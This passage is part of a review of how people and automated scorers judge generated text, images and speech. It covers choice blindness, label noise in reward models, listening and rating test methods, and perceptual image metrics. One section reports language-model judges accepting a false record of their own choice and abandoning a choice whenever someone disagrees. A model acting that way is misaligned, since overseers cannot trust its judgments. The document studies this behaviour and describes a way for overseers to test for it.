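The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as Johansson and colleagues had done, and the evidence from memory was weaker. The 23 participants objected to 60 percent of the swaps, and in a later memory test they identified only 29 percent of the rest. But they also identified only 53 percent of the swaps they had objected to, so the test undercounts the swaps people noticed. If they were just as likely to forget a swap they had noticed but not mentioned, then they noticed roughly half of the swaps they didn't object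 to, after allowing for wrong guesses.

Participants' pupils also widened for swapped faces that they neither reported nor identified later. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them. Or some part of the visual system may have registered the mismatch without awareness, since a wider pupil shows surprise or effort but not what the person knows. Grassi and colleagues favour conscious noticing. Their case is strong for the colour photographs, where people could say which pictures the computer had swapped, but weaker for the faces.

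Their experiments also differed from the original in giving participants five seconds to look before they spoke and eight swaps to notice instead of three. People report more swaps once they become suspicious. Only 24 percent of participants objected to the first swap of the photographs, which is closer to Johansson's result, although 76 percent identified it afterwards. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing card trick may persuade some people that they misremembered their choice, which a computer is less likely to do.

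The reply undermines the claim that most people who say nothing are unaware of what they chose. The problem with stated reasons remains, and in one way is worse. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for the swapped picture, although all ten said they had noticed swaps. If people will, because they think the task requires it, knowingly defend a choice they did not make, a fluent explanation is poor evidence even that they chose the picture.

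However, the remedy depends on the interpretation. Adding a "this is not what I chose" button to the form might lead people to report swaps they notice but would otherwise not mention. It would not help with swaps they fail to notice.

### Swapped answers from an AI system

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment with people rating AI-written text. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from an AI assistant. After half of the pairs, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked them to justify their choice, but in four cases per person it showed the other answer instead.

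Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went unreported, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. Wu used language models to sort the justifications and checked the results by hand. In 21 percent of swaps, the justification matched the swapped answer. One worker described her supposed choice as specific and accurate, citing a claim that appeared only in the answer she had rejected. In another 34.5 percent of swaps, the justification matched the answer the worker had really chosen, and in 35.5 percent it was too vague to match either.

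So workers justified their real choice more often than the swapped one. Many may not have reread the displayed answer, because they had just read both answers and had no reason to expect a different one. If so, they never saw the swap and were describing their real choice from memory.

The 91 percent is a reason to doubt that written justifications would reveal a fault in software that recorded the wrong choices, but it is not an error rate for training data. Wu argues that whether people noticed makes no difference to training, because rating platforms collect clicks and a worker who notices but stays silent leaves the same bad data behind. However, the swaps came after the clicks, so on an ordinary platform the worker's real choice would already be in the database, and her failure to notice a false display would not change it.

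Wu describes a real case of such a fault. In UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings, correcting a scoring error changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the error only months after the dataset's release, when they inspected the data by hand.

Images would probably give different results. A reader has to reread a text to discover that it has changed, whereas an image is visible at once, and Grassi's participants remembered colour photographs well. Image raters also often see both options throughout, so they are less likely to miss a swap. But two portraits from the same prompt can be as alike as two unfamiliar faces, which people remember less well. I would therefore not apply the 91 percent to images, although experiments with pictures already support the broader warning that people may justify choices they did not make.

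### Language models asked to defend their choices

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, partly because the models can write out their reasons. Wu tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of text answers. For each pair, the model chose an answer and explained why. Wu then sent a calmly worded message thanking the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asking for more detail.

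Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false choice in at most 1.5 percent of cases. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. This test was much easier than the one people took, because the model's original choice and explanation were still in the conversation.

Wu then repeated the test but had the models state their first choice without giving reasons. Four of them accepted the false choice significantly more often. The acceptance rate for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. These four models had apparently been using their written reasons as a record to check against. But six models still caught nearly every false statement with only their choice on record.

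Most models changed their choice when the message openly disagreed with them. Wu correctly told the model which answer it had preferred but added, without giving an argument, that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The typical model switched in 91 percent of cases. A model may therefore abandon its choice as soon as someone objects, even if it can remember and explain that choice.

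All fifteen models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so these rates may no longer apply. The rates were also measured on text, and a model that judges images could make the further mistake of describing something that isn't in the picture. But an overseer can still check any judge the same way, by disagreeing without giving a reason and seeing whether the choice changes.

### What wrong labels do to a scorer

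Wu's third experiment tested how wrong choices in the training data affect scorers for text. Wu trained two scorers, one with 86 million adjustable values and one with 2 billion, on about 160,000 pairs of answers after reversing the recorded choice in 0 to 50 percent of the pairs. Wu then measured the scorers' accuracy on new pairs and the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers.

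The gap halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong for the small network and about 33 percent for the larger one. The small network's accuracy fell much more slowly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent wrong labels, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the shrinking gap.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the scorer ranks answers badly, though, since Bradley-Terry gaps only reflect how consistent the choices are. Suppose people prefer one answer 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. If 16 percent of the labels are then reversed at random, the data show it winning only 77 percent of the time:

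0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.77

The corresponding gap is 1.2, a little over half its earlier size, but the better answer still has the higher score. So correctly fitting less consistent data can, by itself, remove much of the scorer's gap. This does no harm if the developer uses the scorer only to pick the best of several outputs. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps can weaken the push towards better outputs relative to the penalty for changing the generator, unless the developer rescales the scores.

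Wu also found changes that do affect ranking. With 10 percent wrong labels, the small scorer disagreed with one trained on the original labels about 11 percent of the time. Its accuracy hardly fell because almost as many of its answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps changed 40 percent of the scorer's choices, compared with 23 percent for the pairs with the largest gaps. Raters are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but Wu reversed all of these, and a rater who guessed would get only about half of them wrong.

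To see the effect on outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the scorers to select the best. Reversing half of the labels leaves no information about what people prefer, and the answers selected by the scorer trained on those labels were no better than random ones, according to a scorer trained on the original labels. The faulty scorer's own top score still kept rising as the number of answers grew. This always happens when the highest score is picked from a larger set, so a rising score is no evidence of better outputs.

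This part of Wu's work should carry over to images more easily than the experiment on people, because image scorers often learn from pairs through the same formula. The exact percentages probably won't carry over, since they differed by a factor of two between Wu's two networks. Developers often collect several votes on each pair of images, which corrects many careless clicks but not a software fault that reverses every vote.

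### How giving reasons can change the choice

Asking people for reasons can also change what they choose. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' rankings was 0.55 among students who only tasted the jams and 0.11 among those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their opinions to match.

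Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for which jam a student should like. A later experiment with posters used a better one, the students' own satisfaction with their choice. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students.

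The effect depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic, in *When Does Explicit Reasoning Impair Decision Making?* (2000), found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating the lengths of rivers. Rating images for taste is closer to the advertisement task, while checking whether a guitar's strings are slack is closer to the river task because working through the details helps.

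Describing a face can also make it harder to recognize, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Of those who then wrote a description of the robber, 38 percent later picked him out of a set of photographs, compared with 64 percent of those who did something else. Alogna and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories in their *Registered Replication Report* (2014). Writing a description lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points when people wrote it soon after the video and saw the photographs 20 minutes later. The drop was about 16 points when they waited 20 minutes and wrote it just before they saw the photographs.

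The effect is therefore real, but it varies with timing and is probably smaller than the first result suggested. It concerns memory, so it may matter little to a rater who can still see both portraits. It may matter more to a listener who describes one voice before hearing the voice she has to compare it with.

A company that wants reasons should therefore record the choice first and ask for the reason afterwards, so that the explanation cannot change that choice. Asking for reasons could still influence later choices. A rater who knows she must justify each click may start to favour images whose advantages are easy to describe, and a scorer trained on her clicks would learn to do the same. To limit this, the company could ask for reasons on a small sample of pairs and keep those pairs out of the training data. It could then test the reasons, for example by changing only the fisherman's eyes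 and showing both versions to new raters. If they choose the two versions equally often, the eyes probably did not put the first rater off.

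## Rating studies: turning many quick judgments into data

An overseer can do little to check a single unexplained rating, but with thousands she can see whether raters agree with each other, whether a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again, and whether raters notice a fault she planted. These checks don't depend on the raters' stated reasons, which may be false even when they are sincere.

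### Five-point ratings of speech and video

The simplest method is to have people rate one item at a time. *Image Quality Assessment in the Modern Age* (Ma and Fang, 2021) describes the usual version, in which a rater picks one of five labels from "bad" to "excellent" and researchers convert the labels to numbers from 1 to 5. The average across raters is the mean opinion score (MOS). If four listeners rate a voice clip 3, 4, 4 and 5, its MOS is 4.

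The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standards for these tests. For television pictures, ITU (2023) recommends at least 15 observers and sessions of no more than half an hour, with about five warm-up items whose ratings are not counted. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so many researchers recruit people online. *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021) is the ITU standard for online speech tests.

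Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, turned an earlier edition of that standard into free software. A listener first takes a hearing test. She then picks the better clip in each of four pairs, to show whether her surroundings are quiet enough, and takes another test to check that she is using both earphones. After some practice, she rates about a dozen clips. For 50 kinds of degraded telephone speech, the online scores correlated at 0.95 with laboratory scores.

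To see whether the results were repeatable, Naderi and Cutler used 700 clips of noisy speech, either untreated or cleaned up by one of four models. They ran the test on five days with different workers each time, about 89 per run. The runs agreed closely on which models were better, although this is not hard with so few models. Agreement on the scores themselves was lower, at 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect, because all the scores in one run could be higher than in another. Agreement rose to 0.91 when the researchers measured how much each model improved on the untreated speech in the same run.

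Video tests work in much the same way. In July, the ITU approved a new edition of its standard, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026). *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (Naderi and Cutler, 2022) adapted an older edition for people watching at home. Its software tests viewers' colour vision and eyesight, checks the screen's brightness by having them count faint shapes, and uses slightly blurred pictures to check how far away they are sitting.

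They tried it on a public dataset of 168 high-definition clips that 24 people had already rated in a laboratory. In five online runs, they discarded 29 percent of submissions and kept an average of 21 ratings per clip. They report that the results were accurate and highly reproducible compared with the laboratory's. But the faults in these clips came from compression and transmission. A generated clip can be sharp and still show a man whose legs swap places as he walks, and the study didn't test how reliably a panel would notice that.

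### Listening tests with a hidden reference

A listener who hears only one clip cannot know what it was supposed to sound like. If noise-removal software changes "fifteen" to "fifty" in a clear, pleasant voice, she will probably rate it highly. According to *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025), one weakness of five-point ratings is that listeners who cannot hear the original miss output that sounds good but is wrong.

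MUSHRA is a listening test that gives listeners the original recording for comparison. According to ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the listener can switch freely between the original and several unlabelled versions of the same passage, which should last about ten seconds. The versions include the output of each system under test, a second copy of the original (the hidden reference) and two deliberately muffled copies (the anchors). The listener rates each version from 0 to 100.

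The hidden reference is identical to the original, so a careful listener should rate it close to 100. The ITU's rule excludes anyone who rates it below 90 on more than 15 percent of the items, or who rates the less muffled anchor above 90 that often. With 20 items, researchers would exclude a listener who made either mistake four times, without having to ask her why.

Lechler and Balić compared the methods on four high-quality codecs, programs that compress speech. In one of their tests, five-point ratings could not separate codecs ranked next to each other, but ratings against an original showed finer differences. They judged the methods against the standard MUSHRA test, and this favours methods that resemble it. Still, it makes sense that people would hear small faults more easily when they can compare with the original.

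### Choosing between two outputs

A generated image has no original to compare it with, so researchers often ask people to choose between two outputs for the same prompt. Ma and colleagues built their image scorer from HPDv3, a dataset of this kind with 1.17 million choices. Its raters first had to pass a test on pairs that 20 professional artists had already judged. By the researchers' measure, agreement among raters averaged 76.5 percent, compared with 59.9 percent in the dataset's predecessor. Some of the choices came from users of the image generator Midjourney rather than from a panel. These users had picked a favourite among the images for a prompt.

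Videos in a pair usually play one after the other. In the comparison version of Naderi and Cutler's video test, a one-second grey screen separates them. Researchers need to vary the order in case people tend to favour the first or the second video.

Paired comparisons also suit human and robot movement, since it is hard to say what a score of 3 for walking would mean. A rater can watch two robot arms lift the same cup, or two animated figures cross the same room, and say which moved better. The clips should match in camera angle and length, or the rater may judge those differences instead. Even then, one rater may choose the smoother movement and another the one that looks less likely to break the cup.

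People often disagree because they use rating scales differently, and having them choose between pairs avoids this problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one expert's average score for a set of images was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One expert gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 to 10 percent of images, and another gave them to 81 percent. The experts' rankings were closer to the group's when they chose between pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). The drawback is that pairs can take many more judgments, since 20 images need 20 ratings from each person but form 190 pairs.

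Researchers also have to decide how to handle ties. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared the same 400 pairs of images and could call a tie. When two of them both chose an image rather than a tie, they chose the same one 83.8 percent of the time. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the raters agreed much more than they did.

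A voting rule can also hide ties. *TIT-Score* (2025) had 15 people judge each pair of images. Under one of its rules, an image wins if at least eight people express a preference and at least 75 percent of those prefer it. An image can therefore win when only six of the 15 people choose it, if two prefer the other image and seven call a tie. In the data, it then looks the same as an image that most of the panel preferred.

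### How a score depends on the rest of the test

The same voice can get quite different scores depending on what else listeners hear. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 304 listeners' ratings of 187 voices, most of them synthetic and some more than a decade old. They then had new listeners rate only the better voices, in four tests that narrowed from the top half to the top 11.

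In the 11-voice test, the lowest-rated voice scored 1.28 points less than it had in the original test, on a scale of 1 to 5. No clip from these 11 voices had received a 1 in the original test, but many did in the new one. Each voice had more than 300 ratings in both tests, so chance can explain only a little of the drop. The listeners were different people, which may explain some of it. But in each test the voices near the bottom lost the most, as we would expect if people stretch the scale to fit what they hear. They didn't stretch it completely, since most ratings were still high.

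The narrower test separated the good voices better. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 voices, only 2 differed by a statistically significant amount in the original test, compared with 25 in the narrower one. The two tests also ranked the voices quite differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.31. A developer comparing several good voices to find the best should therefore leave out the bad ones, even though some of the scores will look worse.

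Cooper and Yamagishi also point to Tacotron 2, a speech system that scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The studies differed in their listeners, sentences and training data, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from better competition. For the same reason, a company that reports a score of 4.5 for its voice has not shown that the voice is better than a rival's that scored 4.2 in another test.

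Even the clips meant to keep ratings consistent can change which system scores higher. Lechler and Balić tried a version of MUSHRA in which listeners rate one system at a time against a fixed anchor and original. The codec Stablecodec scored below another codec, ESC, when the anchor was low-quality, but above it when the anchor was better. The researchers suspect that the particular faults of the poorer anchor caused the reversal, but they could not fully explain it.

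Ratings also depend on the question and the rating method. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) has listeners rate accented speech under four different instructions, including how natural it sounds "as native speech" and how natural it sounds "as non-native speech". Speech with a convincing Spanish accent could reasonably score low on the first and high on the second. Naderi and Cutler found in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025) that the rating method changed which video compression settings they would recommend.

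ITU's television standard warns against interpreting most such ratings in absolute terms. The safest use of an MOS is to compare systems within one test. Anyone who combines ratings from several tests to train a scorer should first check that the tests all share some clips, then use those clips to put the scores on a common scale.

### The human agreement ceiling

Disagreement among raters limits how accurate even a perfect scorer can appear. If two randomly chosen raters pick the same image in 70 percent of pairs, a scorer may still match a rater more than 70 percent of the time. It can learn which image is more popular, and this usually predicts a rater's choice better than another rater's choice does.

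Suppose first that every pair divides people equally, with a share p of raters preferring the more popular image. Two raters agree if they both choose that image or both choose the other one:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

This gives a p of about 0.82. A scorer that always picks the more popular image will therefore match a single rater 82 percent of the time. It will do better against the majority of three raters, because their individual departures from the popular choice partly cancel out:

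p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.91

Against a majority of five, it would reach 95 percent.

Now suppose instead that everyone agrees on 40 percent of the pairs and that people are evenly split on the rest. Two raters still agree 70 percent of the time:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70

This time the best possible scorer matches a single rater only 70 percent of the time. It does no better against a majority of three, because in the evenly split pairs the majority depends on which raters were asked. So if we know only that two raters agree 70 percent of the time, the ceiling could be anywhere from 70 to 82 percent against one rater, and from 70 to 91 percent against a majority of three.

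With three votes per pair, we can't distinguish the two cases, because we would expect unanimous votes on 55 percent of pairs in both. Five votes per pair would help, because we would expect a 3–2 split on 22.5 percent of pairs in the first case and 37.5 percent in the second.

These numbers are realistic. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters compared two Japanese versions of an English recording and had to pick the better one overall. In the test set, three raters were unanimous on 160 pairs and split 2–1 on 116. When the vote is 2–1, only one of the three possible pairings of raters agrees, so the chance that two raters agree is:

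(160 + 116/3) / 276 ≈ 0.72

The same calculation for the Spanish test set gives 64 percent. A scorer with 70 percent accuracy against single raters would be close to its ceiling on the Spanish set but might have room to improve on the Japanese one.

In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), an automated judge of speech agreed with individual raters 65 to 73 percent of the time across six aspects of quality, and with the raters' most common answer 66 to 82 percent of the time. The judge's answers were the same in both comparisons, but using the most common answer removed some of the individual variation. The researchers also left out cases in which no answer had at least two votes, which were probably among the hardest.

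An accuracy figure therefore means little without the number of raters behind each label and the rule for dropping pairs. A scorer that matches raters 75 percent of the time, when they match each other only 70 percent of the time, does not necessarily have better judgment than people, because the average opinion of a large panel might match them 82 percent of the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites two-rater agreement of 60 percent for music and 73 to 77 percent for text summaries, but cautions that such percentages are not directly comparable across studies.

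### Noise and taste

The calculation treats raters as interchangeable. Some of their disagreement is noise, meaning that a rater might choose differently if she saw the same pair tomorrow, but some is taste, meaning that raters consistently prefer different things.

Researchers can distinguish noise from taste by showing people the same pairs again. Suppose 82 percent of raters choose the warmly lit fisherman. If the disagreement is all noise, each rater has an 82 percent chance of choosing him at each showing, and she will repeat her earlier choice in only about 70 percent of such pairs. If it is all taste, she will always repeat her choice. The second showing should come much later, with the images on opposite sides, because otherwise she may remember her answer or keep clicking on the left.

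Adding raters reduces noise, but averaging their scores can hide differences in taste. If half of a panel rates a dramatic voice 2 and the other half rates it 5, its MOS is 3.5, a score that no rater gave. In its MUSHRA standard, the ITU advises researchers to plot the individual scores and analyse the distribution separately if it has more than one peak. A scorer could also exceed the 82 percent ceiling if it is told whose choice it is predicting, because it could learn what that person likes.

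Consistent disagreement can also come from error rather than taste. A rater who never looks at hands, for example, will consistently miss extra fingers. If she sees the same pairs again, her answers may prove stable, but someone has to count the fingers to show that they are wrong.

Some raters are harsher than others. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates each rater's harshness by comparing her scores with the average that other people gave the same clips. If one rater's scores are 0.6 lower on average, the correction adds 0.6 to all of them. This leaves the order of her ratings unchanged, so her particular likes and dislikes remain in the data.

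### Checks that need no reasons

Planted items are the most direct check. In Naderi and Cutler's online tests, a trapping clip contains an instruction to give a specific score, and a gold clip is one the researchers know to be excellent or terrible. In their speech study, agreement between scores across the five runs was 0.705 for submissions that passed the gold item and 0.063 for those that failed it, where 1 is perfect. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in size, but the scores from submissions that failed were close to useless.

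Gold items are usually easy, so a rater can pass them by noticing that a clip sounds terrible and still miss a faint metallic ring in another clip. To find out whether raters notice subtle faults, researchers have to add some to the test clips deliberately.

Questions of taste have no known right answers to use as checks, so Ma and colleagues used the artists' choices instead. Applicants had to match those choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing, but a careful person who agrees with the artists on 70 percent of such pairs would fail about three times in four. The test therefore removes some careful people with different tastes as well as careless ones, so the agreement among those who remain will overstate how much people in general agree.

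Response times can reveal people who answer without looking or listening. *WhispSynth* (2026) gives listeners five seconds to score each clip and records when they answer, and Naderi and Cutler's video software makes people watch each clip to the end. But a fast answer isn't necessarily careless, since some faults are obvious at once, and a slow answer may come from someone who was distracted.

Researchers can also look for raters who often disagree with everyone else. This catches people who click at random, but it also flags the only person who noticed a malformed ear. The ITU advises investigating an unusual score before removing it, for example by watching a recording of the session or asking the listener whether the score reflected her opinion. A recording is better evidence because people sometimes defend scores they never gave.

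None of these checks will find an error that all raters share. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 15 listeners compare pairs of speech clips. In 12 of the pairs, both clips were the same recording, but one was 6 decibels louder. Listeners preferred the louder clip 61 percent of the time, counting ties as half, although the speech was no better. The exact size of the preference is uncertain because there were so few of these pairs.

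Listeners who tend to prefer the louder clip could pass every check, because they would still recognise a terrible clip, take their time, repeat their choices and agree with each other. Adding more of these listeners would strengthen the bias in the majority vote. If each has a 61 percent chance of choosing the louder clip, the majority of nine will choose it about 75 percent of the time. A scorer trained on the majority's choices would learn that louder speech is better, and would predict new raters' choices more accurately because of it.

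Huo and colleagues found the preference because they changed only the volume. The same test would work for images: researchers could change only a portrait's colour saturation and see whether raters prefer one version. Once researchers know about such an error, they can often prevent it. *AudioCALM* (2026), for example, sets all clips to the same loudness before anyone rates them. But researchers can only test for the influences they think of, and raters are unlikely to be able to suggest the others.

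## Perceptual metrics: formulas and networks fitted to human ratings

People often cannot say what makes one image look worse than another, but researchers can write down a guess as a formula and check its results against people's ratings. Such a formula, or a network that does the same job, is called a perceptual metric. Engineers have worked on these metrics since at least the 1970s, mainly to measure how much compression, noise or blur has damaged a photograph, so most metrics compare a copy with an undamaged original.

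These metrics compare an image with an original, so they cannot directly grade a generated portrait, which has none. Their history is still relevant because it shows that a score can match human ratings on average and be badly wrong about particular images.

### Pixel errors and structural similarity

The simplest widely used metric is mean squared error (MSE). A computer stores a greyscale image as one brightness value per pixel, usually between 0 and 255. MSE is the average squared difference between the copy and the original, where m is the number of pixels:

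MSE = (1/m) × Σ (copy − original)²

Engineers often report it as PSNR, which puts the same number on a logarithmic scale where higher is better.

MSE depends only on the size of the errors, but people also care where the errors fall and what pattern they make. Duanmu and colleagues show this with seven altered copies of one photograph that differ drastically in quality, although each has an MSE of about 300. In one copy, the only change is that every pixel's brightness has shifted by the same amount, which must be about 17 steps because 17.3² is about 300. Other copies are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

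Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and colleagues published structural similarity (SSIM) in 2004. Their guess was that people care more about the pattern in each part of an image than about exact brightness. SSIM compares the two images through a small window that slides across them. At each position it multiplies two fractions:

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + a) / (m₁² + m₂² + a) × (2c + b) / (v₁ + v₂ + b)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness in the two windows, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances, which reflect contrast. The covariance, c, is high when light and dark fall in the same places. The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all positions, and it is 1 for identical images.

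Suppose a window in the original has an average brightness of 100. Adding 17.3 to every pixel lowers the first fraction only to 0.99 and leaves the second at 1. If blurring instead halves the contrast without changing the average or the pattern, the first fraction stays at 1 and the second falls to 0.8. So losing detail lowers SSIM much more than changing the brightness does.

SSIM gave the brightness-shifted copy 0.98, the noisy one 0.80, the blurred one 0.79 and the compressed one 0.74, which is a clear improvement on MSE. But the lowest scores, 0.64 and 0.43, went to copies that had been shifted vertically or rotated. SSIM penalizes small movements that people hardly count as damage, because it compares the same position in both images. If a striped scarf moves by the width of one stripe, for example, its dark stripes lie where the light ones were.

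### LPIPS: comparing features from a recognition network

LPIPS, which Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues published in 2018, takes its patterns from a neural network trained to recognize objects in photographs instead of from a researcher's guess. The network processes an image in layers, and at each position in a layer it produces a list of numbers called features. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and parts of objects.

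To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through the network and scales each list of features to the same length. It then subtracts one list from the other at every position, multiplies each difference by a learned weight, and squares and adds the results. Finally it averages over the positions in each layer and adds up the layers:

d(x, y) = Σ over layers (1/N) Σ over positions ‖w × (features of x − features of y)‖²

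N is the number of positions in the layer, w holds its weights, and the double bars stand for the length of the list, treated as a vector. A larger d means the images should look less alike.

The weights in LPIPS come from people's choices in BAPPS, a dataset of about 484,000 judgments according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). In its main task, people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the original. Training adjusts the weights so that LPIPS gives the chosen version the smaller distance.

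A metric's score on BAPPS is the average share of people who agree with its choices. If four out of five people choose the first version, a metric earns 0.8 for choosing it too and 0.2 for choosing the other. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) lists scores for people and for the older metrics. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, give scores for LPIPS on four groups of images that real image-processing programs had produced. In percent, the scores are:

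| Program's task | People | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging images | 73.4 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 70.5 |
| Adding frames to video | 68.6 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 63.0 |
| Colouring images | 68.8 | 62.5 | 52.2 | 62.5 |
| Sharpening blurred video | 67.1 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 60.5 |

LPIPS closes about two thirds of the gap between PSNR's score and the human score on enlarged images, but none of it on colourised images. SSIM does worse than PSNR in three of the four groups, although its inventors designed it to match human vision better. The human score measures how well one person's choices match other people's, so a perfect metric could exceed it.

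LPIPS predicts people's tacit judgments of image similarity better than SSIM does, but it does little to explain them because it consists of a network's features and a long list of weights. SSIM is a short formula, so anyone can read its assumptions about vision and dispute them.

### DreamSim and the metrics of 2025 and 2026

BAPPS covers small patches with faults such as blur and noise, so a metric that does well on it may still compare whole scenes poorly. DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues published in 2023, deals with larger differences. It combines features from three networks: CLIP and OpenCLIP, which were trained to match images with captions, and DINO, which was trained on images alone. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their combined features (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, *LipSim*, 2023). Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers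 point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Fu and colleagues then trained DreamSim further on NIGHTS, a dataset of people's choices between synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, perspective and the number of objects. After this training, it matched the human choice on 96.2 percent of test cases, up from 90.8 percent. This doesn't show that DreamSim is much closer to people than LPIPS, because NIGHTS and BAPPS contain different images and are scored differently. NIGHTS counts a single answer as correct for each case, whereas BAPPS gives credit according to how people's votes divide.

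By September 2026, the best metric still depended on the test. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) presents a model that scored 68.8 percent on BAPPS, the highest score in the comparison, but DreamSim still did better on NIGHTS. DreamSim also did best in a texture test in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026). It was more consistent than LPIPS and another metric, DISTS, in rating two pieces of the same texture as closer to each other than a real piece and a generated imitation.

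The strongest new candidate is TPIPS, which lets the user say what kind of similarity matters. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) point out that two pictures of a cow can match in colour but differ in pose, so the question of which of two pictures is more like a third may have no correct answer. They collected about a million judgments by showing people three images at a time, naming an aspect such as lighting or background, and asking which image was the odd one out.

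They then trained a vision-language model on these choices. If it rates images 2 and 3 as very similar in the named aspect, it predicts that people will pick image 1 as the odd one out. TPIPS agreed with people better than the leading general-purpose models did, including on the outputs of 17 image-processing programs not used in its training. On tests of overall similarity, it also beat the alternatives that Wang and colleagues tried. The general-purpose models had no training on the new judgments, so the comparison favours TPIPS somewhat. But its success suggests that older metrics and people disagreed partly because the question did not say what kind of similarity to judge.

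A perceptual metric may not need to be trained on human judgments. Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, trained a network only to remove noise from photographs. Their metric adds noise to two images at many levels and compares the network's errors in removing it. Its rankings of damaged photographs match people's ratings about as well as those of metrics trained on such ratings, although it needs a different setting to do well on textures. This suggests that part of what people perceive as damage is a departure from how photographs normally look.

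It is unclear which metric to trust for subtle damage. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, compressed 70 images in many ways, in steps much smaller than most people would notice, and ran 36 metrics on the 9,618 results. The metrics disagreed substantially, especially about images compressed by neural networks, which can invent plausible details. Some of the metrics must be wrong, but we can't tell which ones because people have not yet rated these images.

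### Searching for a metric's worst mistakes

Metrics that disagree give researchers a cheap way to find mistakes. In 2008, Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed maximum differentiation, which searches for the pair of images on which two metrics disagree most. Wang and Ma (2020), in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, write it as:

find images x and y that maximise A(x) − A(y), while B(x) = B(y)

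To compare two metrics, A and B, researchers search for a pair of images, x and y, that B scores as equally good but A scores as far apart as possible, with x ahead. People then look at the pair. If x is clearly better, B fails to measure an important difference. If the images look equally good, A exaggerates the difference. If y is better, both metrics are wrong. The researchers then swap A and B and search again.

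The original method built the images by changing pixels step by step, which could produce very unnatural pictures. A later version picks the pair from a large collection of realistic images. Other researchers have used the same idea to compare object-recognition networks, using images they call "controversial stimuli".

Wang and Ma applied the version with realistic images to a no-reference metric, which grades an image without comparing it to an original. A scorer of portraits must work the same way. The metric's rank correlations with people's ratings on four standard databases were between 0.82 and 0.90. Wang and Ma searched 100,000 damaged photographs for those where its scores differed most from the scores of nine metrics that do use the original. When 15 people rated the selected images, the metric's correlation with their ratings was only 0.63.

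This figure does not estimate the metric's performance on ordinary images, because the search picked difficult ones. To improve the metric, Wang and Ma trained it further on the new ratings and ran the search again. Its correlation was 0.82 on the second set of images and 0.81 on a third, so the search was still finding mistakes. After two rounds of this training, the metric also did slightly better than before on all four standard databases.

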